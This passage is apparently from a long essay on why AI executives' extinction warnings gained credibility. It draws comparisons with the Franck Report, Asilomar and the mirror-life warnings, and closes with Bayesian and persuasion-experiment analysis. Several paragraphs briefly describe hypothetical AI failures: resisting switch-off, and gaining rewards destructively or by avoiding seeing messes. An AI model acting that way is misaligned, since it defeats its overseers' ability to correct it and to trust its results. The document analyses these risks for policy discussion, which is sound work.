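The last row falls outside commercial calculation. A tobacco executive could avoid the harm by not smoking, as the industry's own publicist John Hill did, but the head of an AI company would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. Someone who believes in that danger has a selfish reason to want every developer restrained. But a warning that does a company so little harm is also easy to give without believing it. By the same reasoning, AI companies will probably talk more freely about extinction than about injuries that a court could trace to a product already on sale.

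It also suggests that scientists with nothing to sell should find it easiest to warn about their own work. They have done so several times, with very different results.

### The physicists of 1945

In June 1945, after Germany's surrender and five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the American government a secret warning about the weapon they had helped to create. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described them as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They thought that dropping the bomb on Japan without notice would destroy other countries' trust in any American proposal to ban such weapons. They suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island instead, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

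Franck and his colleagues also argued that if a ban was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the start of the race until it had a substantial stockpile, which would take five or six years. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

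The government's own scientific panel consisted of J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They then said they had no special competence in political and military problems, although their advice on using the bomb concerned such a problem.

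Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and written the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to start work on a bomb. On 17 July, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), not to use the bomb against Japan until the Allies had published their terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

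Groves later looked for evidence of wrongdoing that he could use to punish Szilard but found none. Most of the other signers did not continue working in the weapons industry, either because they could not get security clearance or because they still objected to the weapons. Although they had no sales at risk, their warning could still end their careers.

### The biologists who paused

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that the altered bacteria might infect people. Berg agreed to wait because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, and Mertz eventually gave up the experiment.

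Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that if Mertz had been less cautious, she could have been the first person to demonstrate gene cloning, in which bacteria copy a gene that researchers have inserted into them. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from her, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco did it in 1973, using bacterial genes instead of a tumour virus, and became the legal inventors of the technique.

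Their success led other scientists to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and it turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The first would give bacteria types of drug resistance that their species lacked, and the second would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. At a meeting the year before, Francis Black of Yale had suggested that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save. Many scientists protested against the letter, but every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,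 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment with a level of precaution. The laboratory precautions ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which included airlocks and showers on exit. A second scale covered the bacteria. At its middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

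Politicians proposed laws on recombinant DNA during the 1970s but passed none of them. The guidelines worked mainly because scientists were used to following NIH committees and the agency could withhold grants. Within a few years, researchers found that the dangers were minimal. The pause therefore shows that scientists were able to stop, but it is poor evidence that they are good at judging which of their discoveries are dangerous.

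Their motives were also more self-interested than the usual account suggests. David Baltimore, who helped write the letter, told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. The quotation comes from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, but it helps explain what happened. Scientists who wrote their own rules kept control of their research, so they gained from influencing regulation even with no profit in prospect.

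Commercial interest in the technology also began early. Yi found that Cohen sent Stanford's licensing office a description of the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared. Stanford applied for a patent that November, three months before Asilomar, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) points out that company representatives attended the conference. The work with the clearest commercial promise was putting animal genes into bacteria so that they would make insulin and other drugs. The letter's signers did not ask scientists to defer this work, only not to undertake it lightly. Later, when laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules.

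### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that no one create mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and bacteria-killing viruses recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

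In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that mirror life would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had both hoped to help create mirror life, and the group included recipients of a $3 million grant that the National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to design and build mirror cells.

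The group asked for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and for steps to stop anyone producing a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. This meant others could accept the proposal without giving up much. Mirror bacteria might have been used to make such molecules, but chemists have other ways to make them.

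So far the response has been encouraging, though nearly all of it is voluntary. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that no one is thought to be trying to create mirror bacteria now. Two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for such work, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, according to the news site ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed a code of conduct and voluntary commitments that could help prepare for government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) were still urging American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties, since both take a long time.

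They may have that time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. But laboratories are improving the necessary techniques for unrelated and often admirable reasons, such as building ordinary synthetic cells. A promise not to make mirror bacteria doesn't slow that work.

### Why only some of these warnings worked

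Scientists' warnings can fail even when no large business stands in their way. The biologists of 1974 and the scientists who warned about mirror life succeeded before any industry existed, although the biologists had patents pending. The physicists of 1945 faced no commercial opposition either, but they failed completely. They were up against a government at war that had paid for the bomb and intended to use it. Franck and his colleagues had anticipated the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on their money.

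A better explanation is that the warnings worked when the people giving them could act on them. Berg could stop his own experiments and had enough standing to persuade others in a small field to do the same, and the field's main funder could discipline anyone who refused. The mirror-life group included several of the people most likely to create mirror life, whereas Szilard could only ask others to act. It also helped that the biologists wanted to stop only a narrow set of experiments and could continue most of their work. I doubt these are the only conditions that matter, and with only three cases, a fourth could easily break the pattern.

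AI partly resembles these cases. The head of a frontier AI company can stop the company's work, as Berg could stop his, but has far more money at stake and rivals that don't have to do the same. Governments also value AI for its military uses, as they did the bomb. To stop, the companies would have to give up their main product, whereas the biologists gave up a few experiments.

### What the founders said before they had products

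Well before they were selling AI, several founders of AI companies said that it might be catastrophic. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, named AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered disease, in an interview published on the online forum LessWrong in 2011. He put the chance of disaster from badly made AI at perhaps 5%, perhaps 50%, and said that nobody had a good estimate.

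In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote the blog post that Senator Blumenthal later quoted. He was then running Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. In a second post soon after, he called on governments to regulate superhuman AI and hoped the rules would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". That June he told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

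Amodei's early record is less dramatic. In 2016, while working at Google, he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in which AI systems cause harm that their designers never intended. Its examples include a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, and a robot that learns to avoid seeing messes because it is rewarded for seeing none. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. The paper is therefore good evidence of a long-standing interest in safety, but weak evidence that he already feared extinction. He has since put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, as recorded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of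 Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

These statements make it hard to argue that the founders invented the danger in 2023 to sell chatbots or influence a bill. They don't rule out other motives, such as attracting the investors and staff a new company needs long before it has customers. Some of DeepMind's most willing early backers, such as Jaan Tallinn, feared superintelligence. The industry was also likely from the start to attract people who feared what they were building, because someone who expects AI to transform the world has a reason both to fear it and to start an AI company.

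### The argument for building it anyway

Anyone who holds these fears and still builds AI needs a justification. OpenAI's founders discussed theirs in emails made public in 2024 during Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk has similarly said that he competes in AI because it would happen even without him.

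Some AI companies argue that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that how safe it is depends on who builds it first. They believe they would be more careful than the likely alternative. They also argue that a company working on the most advanced models can study their dangers directly, and that governments will listen to it. They conclude that a person who fears AI should build it while warning everyone else about it.

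None of these steps is absurd, but each is convenient for someone who wants to run an AI company, and outsiders can check hardly any of them. Anyone can also make the same argument. Altman and Musk used it against Google. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, on the view that if powerful AI was coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be among the leaders. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each new company was supposed to make the race safer, but it also added a competitor for the others to worry about.

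A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether a new company speeds up the race. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival builds the technology first and 15% if the founder's own company does. If the new company has a one-in-three chance of winning, joining the race lowers the overall risk by less than two percentage points. If its arrival also makes everyone hurry, and that adds two points, the founder has slightly increased the risk. People can disagree in good faith about such small differences, and a founder who wants to build a company will find it easy to settle on the favourable estimate.

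OpenAI's founders did not entirely trust one another with the technology either. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). They also objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him become a dictator himself. These suspicions make it hard to be confident that the right people are building AI.

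The Manhattan Project is a historical test of the argument. Franck and his colleagues explained that American scientists had started work on the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one. By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and it appeared to them that the Germans had made much less progress. The project continued under the control of people who had other uses for the bomb. The scientists' fear had been sincere and reasonable, but they could not undo the work it had led them to do.

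Scher and his colleagues, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describe worried AI developers as stuck in a collective action problem. Each would prefer that everyone slowed down, but none gains much by slowing down alone. On this view, a company head can consistently warn about AI and keep building it. A company head who didn't mean the warning would behave the same way, but the two should respond differently when a government offers to bind all developers at once.

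### The executives who disagreed

Much of the technology industry never joined in the warnings. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In November 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation in June 2023 but avoided a question about extinction. LeCun went further and said the company heads who issued warnings were spreading fear to control regulation.

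This is evidence against the view that the warnings simply served the industry, since the largest companies would then have passed up an easy advantage. One reply is that the companies had different interests. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and would lose business if governments limited the computing power used in training. Meta let others download and modify its models for free, which a licensing system could have made difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic had less to fear from licences, because they kept control of their models and expected to qualify.

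Business interests clearly affected what executives wanted the public to hear. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes how Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Altman also became more cheerful in public as OpenAI grew. In a November 2023 interview he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a long essay on AI's future in September 2024 the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs. He may have changed his mind, but by then legislators were also drafting bills, so the added chance of regulation had become a more serious downside of warning the public.

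But interests do not fully explain why some makers warn and others don't. In June 2023, weeks after Kevin Scott had signed the extinction statement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Scott and Nadella worked for the same shareholders and sold the same products, so they probably differed in what they believed.

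## Why outside advocates were laughed at

Founders such as Legg and Altman had voiced their early fears mostly on blogs and in interviews that few people outside the field read. Until 2023 the public heard about AI catastrophe mainly from outside advocates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest outside advocates, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2000. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) traces the framing of the later debate to a 2001 work of his. In that framing, the first machines to far exceed human intelligence will be hostile or friendly, depending on the goals their makers give them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to many more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Late that year the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that an AI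 able to redesign itself would outpace humans, who evolve slowly. None of the four was selling AI, though Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, was the closest to an insider.

### Mars and the Luddites

AI researchers had rejected such warnings before most of the public heard them. In 2009 the field's main professional society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes that verdict and a long list of insults critics have used since, including "AI weenies", "fearmongers" and "Frankenstein complex". Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who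 shares the advocates' fears, and he chose the worst of many examples.

The most famous put-down came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison a year later, telling a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

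In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The winners received 27% of a public vote, beating nine other nominees, including states that had banned red-light cameras (ITIF, 2016). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened policymakers and could reduce funding for AI research.

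Atkinson singled out Hawking and Elon Musk, while granting that neither was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in AI research. Musk was by then a maker himself, as Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) pointed out, because he was co-chairman of OpenAI. OpenAI was less than two weeks old when ITIF announced its nominees, so the award is weak evidence of how people treat makers, but it does show that Musk was ridiculed despite having money in the technology.

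### The sceptics' arguments

Ng joked about the danger, but he also had reasons for dismissing it. He saw no realistic path from the software of 2015 to anything that would turn against people, and he worried more about jobs. Translation systems, he pointed out, had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it, so human-level AI would need very different methods. He thought it might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), a 2015 discussion on an online forum where many of the advocates wrote, one reader defended him, writing that his remark about not knowing how to work on the problem productively seemed accurate.

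Ng's argument assumes that the danger is remote and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet. The second assumption was already weakening in 2016, when Bostrom's institute sent the White House four "shovel ready" research topics. One was how to build an algorithm that has no incentive to resist being switched off, which the institute was already studying with DeepMind. Another was how to stop a system from earning rewards in destructive ways, such as causing problems so that it can be rewarded for solving them. The first assumption also looks weaker now, although Ng knew more about the technology than most of the people who repeated his joke. The comparison with Mars further assumes that the problem would arrive slowly and visibly, whereas advocates feared a system that nobody would get a second chance to correct.

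Bostrom's institute was answering a public request for information on AI, which drew 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes several from sceptics. The AAAI reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence and asked the government not to curtail research "because of false perceptions of threat", but it also wanted funding for a discipline of AI safety engineering. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, blamed the media for featuring "celebrity non-experts". The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

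The government's own conclusion was more careful. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that human-level AI was at least decades away. This view had some historical support, since the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took forty years. The report also argued that the fears should have little influence on policy even if justified, because the government should do almost exactly the same things either way: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund longer-term research.

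The reasoning behind that rejection was fairly strong for the decisions of 2016. But it works only for policies that are worth having whether or not the danger is real, such as safety research. It does not cover a pause in training or licences for the most powerful models, which few people would want unless they thought the danger might be real. Officials were also counting on having time to change course. President Obama told Wired that it was prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, and that if it took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming "and figure it out".

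Yampolskiy sorts the objections into six groups, from technical ones (superintelligence is impossible, or people could always turn it off) to ones about priorities, and replies to many of them. To the claim that superintelligence is too far off to matter, he answers that making it safe might take even longer than building it. He likens the critics to people who deny climate change, but concedes that "skepticism" is a fair name for doubts about future systems, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. That concession considerably weakens the comparison, because Exxon's managers disputed forecasts that their own scientists had made and that anyone could later check against measured temperatures, while Ng had no comparable forecasts to consider.

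Yampolskiy also suspected that AI risk sceptics in the industry had a conflict of interest. He cited the history of tobacco and oil to argue that we shouldn't expect people in an industry to support rules that limit it. But two years later, Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing for AI.

### The White House briefing of 30 March 2023

On 29 March 2023, as the pause letter made the news, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

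Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the prediction in the White House press room the next day. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), is dated Thursday, 30 March. Doocy's own network also gives Thursday in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, though some news reports, such as Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*, give Friday.

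Much of the briefing concerned Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just arrested, and a school shooting in Nashville. Shortly before AI came up, a reporter introduced a question as not a matter of life or death, then asked whether President Biden would go to a baseball game. Doocy then asked about the pause letter. He said a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the administration to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre gave the routine answer that the administration had addressed many of these challenges in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

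Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI had predicted that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked, and she talked again about the comprehensive process. He asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She replied that the administration was taking the subject very seriously, but that Doocy had described the risks "in a very dramatic way", and there was more laughter. Doocy asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. She thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and returned to Gershkovich.

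Doocy had changed the claim slightly. Yudkowsky predicted the deaths if someone built a superhuman AI, while Doocy's version predicted them if nobody paused. Yudkowsky had also written that the danger did not depend on whether AI was conscious, so the question about self-awareness missed his point, as the Chamber of Commerce had in 2016. Some of the laughter was probably for Doocy's deadpan manner, and a transcript can't show what anyone in the room believed. One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a copy of the article on an online forum, compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers struggle to make anyone care about an approaching comet. Another, also from within the movement, objected to the call for military strikes.

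Jean-Pierre faced a similar question on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, and the White House transcript of that briefing records no laughter in response.

| | 30 March, on the pause letter | 30 March, on Yudkowsky | 30 May, on the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, as the reporter described it | A thousand of the world's smartest people | An expert from MIRI | A group of experts |
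| Danger, as the reporter described it | Profound risks to society and humanity | Everyone on Earth will die | Extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and a pandemic |
| Laughter in the transcript | None | Repeated | None |
| Jean-Pierre's answer | Existing principles, a process under way | A joke, then the process | AI's risks must come down first, and companies must make products safe before release |

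In May the reporter asked whether Biden agreed with the experts, and Jean-Pierre did not say. Although the reporter had spoken only of experts, Jean-Pierre attributed the statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs" (Musk had not signed it) and mentioned that Biden and Vice President Harris had recently hosted several chief executives.

The comparison is suggestive, but the warnings differed in wording as well as in who gave them. At the March briefing, Jean-Pierre answered a question about AI risk seriously when nobody mentioned universal death. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may explain much of the change in mood since 2016, but it came before both briefings.

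### What a new messenger could change

Of the problems outside advocates faced, lack of standing was the easiest for makers to overcome. The roboticist Brooks (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complained about news stories based on the opinions of eminent scientists who did not work in the field. Yudkowsky had neither a university post nor a product. Critics could hardly tell Altman or Hassabis that they had never built an AI system. Russell's experience suggests that standing helps only up to a point. As Yampolskiy quotes him, technical audiences answered with "But, but, but", then denied the problem, named something more important or offered a quick fix. Still, they responded to him with objections rather than the jokes Yudkowsky was getting.

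No machine had ever escaped control and killed a population, so advocates had no past case to cite and no trend to measure, and the makers could not change that. The Niskanen Center had told the White House that officials should avoid alarming language if the risk could not be quantified. The company heads who signed the extinction statement may have known more than outsiders about what their next models could do, but they published no data with the statement.

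The danger also sounded like fiction, whoever described it. The 2009 panel, Atkinson and the White House officials all brought up science fiction when they discussed it. Most people had first come across the idea as entertainment, although an event can resemble a film and still happen. The extinction statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helped because governments already have agencies to deal with both, but that wording came from an outside organisation.

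Yudkowsky's proposal was no use to a press secretary, and he did not expect any government to adopt it. Outside advocates could have more success when they asked for less. In 2016, the officials who dismissed superintelligence as a guide to policy still recommended investing in research on longer-term AI and its challenges, much as Bostrom's institute had urged. MIRI called the result very promising. Makers do not always offer usable proposals either, and the extinction statement contained none.

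Officials probably also worried about how they would look, though this is an inference from their behaviour, since people seldom admit to such a motive. An official who repeated Yudkowsky's forecast in March 2023 might have been laughed at too, while one who ignored it faced no immediate risk. By June the same official could cite the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and could blame them if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Musk's Luddite award suggests that a warning from one famous maker had not been enough to protect officials from ridicule, but three competitors signing the same sentence gave them much more protection.

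## Why a warning against one's own interest is believed

American courts usually refuse to consider what someone said outside the courtroom. They make an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the remark was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Lawyers call such a remark a statement against interest. The term is also used more loosely for any claim that people believe more readily because it appears to harm the speaker's interests. The company heads who signed the extinction statement seemed to be making such a claim, since they were disparaging the product they sold. Warnings from outside advocates such as Yudkowsky lacked that advantage.

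Listeners are often right to give extra weight to statements made against the speaker's own interest. But they need to know what the speaker stands to lose, and a modest mistake about that can cancel most of the effect.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For a warning it reads:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

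Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If someone would give the same warning whatever the facts, the ratio is 1, and the warning should not change a listener's beliefs, even if the person is sincere and happens to be right.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. An outside advocate would almost certainly warn if the danger were real, but would probably warn even if it weren't, because people become advocates when they are already worried. A maker of the technology would often keep quiet about a real danger and would rarely invent one. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

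| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advocate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | about 6% | about 1% |
| Maker | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | about 34% | about 3% |
| Maker with a hidden gain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | about 8% | about 4% |

The maker's warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 10, from 1:19 to 10:19, which is a probability of about 34%. Although the maker in this example is only about half as likely as the advocate to warn of a real danger, its warning is far more informative because a maker with nothing to gain hardly ever raises a false alarm.

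The last row changes only the maker's false-alarm rate, on the assumption that a hidden gain raises it from 5% to 30%. The gain might be favourable rules, or publicity for the technology's power, which Serazio (2026) has in mind in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. At that rate, the warning is worth little more than the advocate's. Even a listener who thinks the gain is only as likely as not to exist should expect false alarms 17.5% of the time and end up at about 13%, which removes nearly three-quarters of the warning's effect.

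The listener's initial estimate of the danger also matters. Someone who agreed with Ng about Mars might have put it at one chance in a thousand, and the maker's warning should raise that estimate only to about 1%. That person could reason well and still dismiss the warning.

Warnings from several makers should be more convincing than a warning from one if the makers reach them independently. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 10, should move the listener from 5% to about 84%. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were hardly independent. They knew much of the same research, recruited from the same small group of people and signed the same sentence. If a shared motive would have led all three to sign whether or not the danger was real, the second and third signatures add no evidence to the first.

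### What listeners do in experiments

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Participants read an interview with a convicted criminal, who argued either for stricter courts or for more lenient ones, while others read the same arguments from a respected public official. Aronson later wrote in his textbook *The Social Animal* that the criminal was unpersuasive when arguing for leniency but about as persuasive as the official when arguing for strictness. Rozenberg Quarterly cites the experiment in support of the general rule that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

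A later experiment separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published it in 1978, and Wood (1978) also describes it in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Rapid changes might put the company in financial trouble, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether the lawyer had a background with industry or environmental groups, and whether the audience was company workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

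Participants saw a lawyer with an environmental past as sincere but one-sided. They assumed that this background had shaped the lawyer's beliefs, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants doubted the lawyer's sincerity and suspected a reporting bias, meaning that the lawyer was distorting the truth to please the audience. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer had come from industry or was addressing the company's workers.

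The knowledge bias explains much of the trouble outside advocates had. A listener could think Yudkowsky was sincere and still discount his warning, because someone who has spent years worrying about AI will tend to see danger in it. Company heads seemed free of that bias, since running an AI company gives a person reason to think well of AI. They were less clearly free of the reporting bias. The senators who heard Altman in May 2023 regretted their failure to regulate social media, so when he asked them for rules, he was telling them roughly what they hoped to hear.

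Wood's thesis experiment suggests that a surprising speaker can also make people pay less attention to the arguments. She had 288 students read interviews with a fictional student who favoured or opposed free speech and later took a position on restricting pornography on campus. When that position was unexpected, readers thought the speaker less biased and more influenced by facts. They also remembered fewer of the speaker's arguments than readers who knew nothing of the speaker's background. Wood thought they cared little about the topic and used the speaker's apparent fairness as a shortcut. Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite in 1975 with topics that mattered more to students, such as the job market they would graduate into. The thesis is weaker evidence on persuasion, because the effect on opinions was marginal and the results and discussion sections report it in opposite directions.

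Politicians can win trust in the same way. In 2010 David Combs and Peter Keller reported three studies in which a candidate either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. When the candidate praised an opponent, participants found him more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him, whatever his party. In *Building trust in a counterinsurgency context*, Combs, Garris and colleagues describe two such experiments in the United States and a third in Saudi Arabia with the same result. They wanted to help soldiers gain local people's trust during an insurgency.

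That purpose shows a weakness in the effect. Participants were responding to the appearance of sacrifice, and anyone who knows this can create that appearance without giving anything up. For example, a candidate can seem to make a sacrifice by praising an opponent when the praise actually wins votes.

### The Republicans and the climate scientists

The experiment closest to the AI warnings concerns climate change, another disputed danger. The political scientists Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether people would accept the scientific consensus more readily from someone whose party usually rejected it. In The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, they described a pilot with 970 people and then a larger experiment with 1,338, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

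All participants read a short article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. One group read nothing else. The other groups also read a correction describing the consensus, which the researchers attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Participants then gave their views on whether scientists agree, whether people affect the climate and whether the problem is serious.

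Corrections from scientists helped moderately. Republicans and independents were most likely to accept a correction from a Republican, which raised their view of the problem's seriousness by as much as 15% more than one from a scientist. Democrats, too, agreed with climate science more after hearing from a Republican than from a Democrat. Trust in their own side might explain the Republicans' response, but not the Democrats'. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who accepts climate science is surprising and may suffer politically for it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost a primary election in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

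Other researchers have had less success with similar messages. In experiments summarised by PoliSciData, Chockalingam and colleagues found that attributing a scientific correction to the reader's own party did not make it more effective, while attributing it to the opposing party made it less credible. Wood also notes that earlier studies of unexpected speakers did not always produce the predicted effect, and that few had checked what listeners expected. The effect is probably real, but less dependable than the story of the criminal and the courts suggests.

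### Expertise and sacrifice

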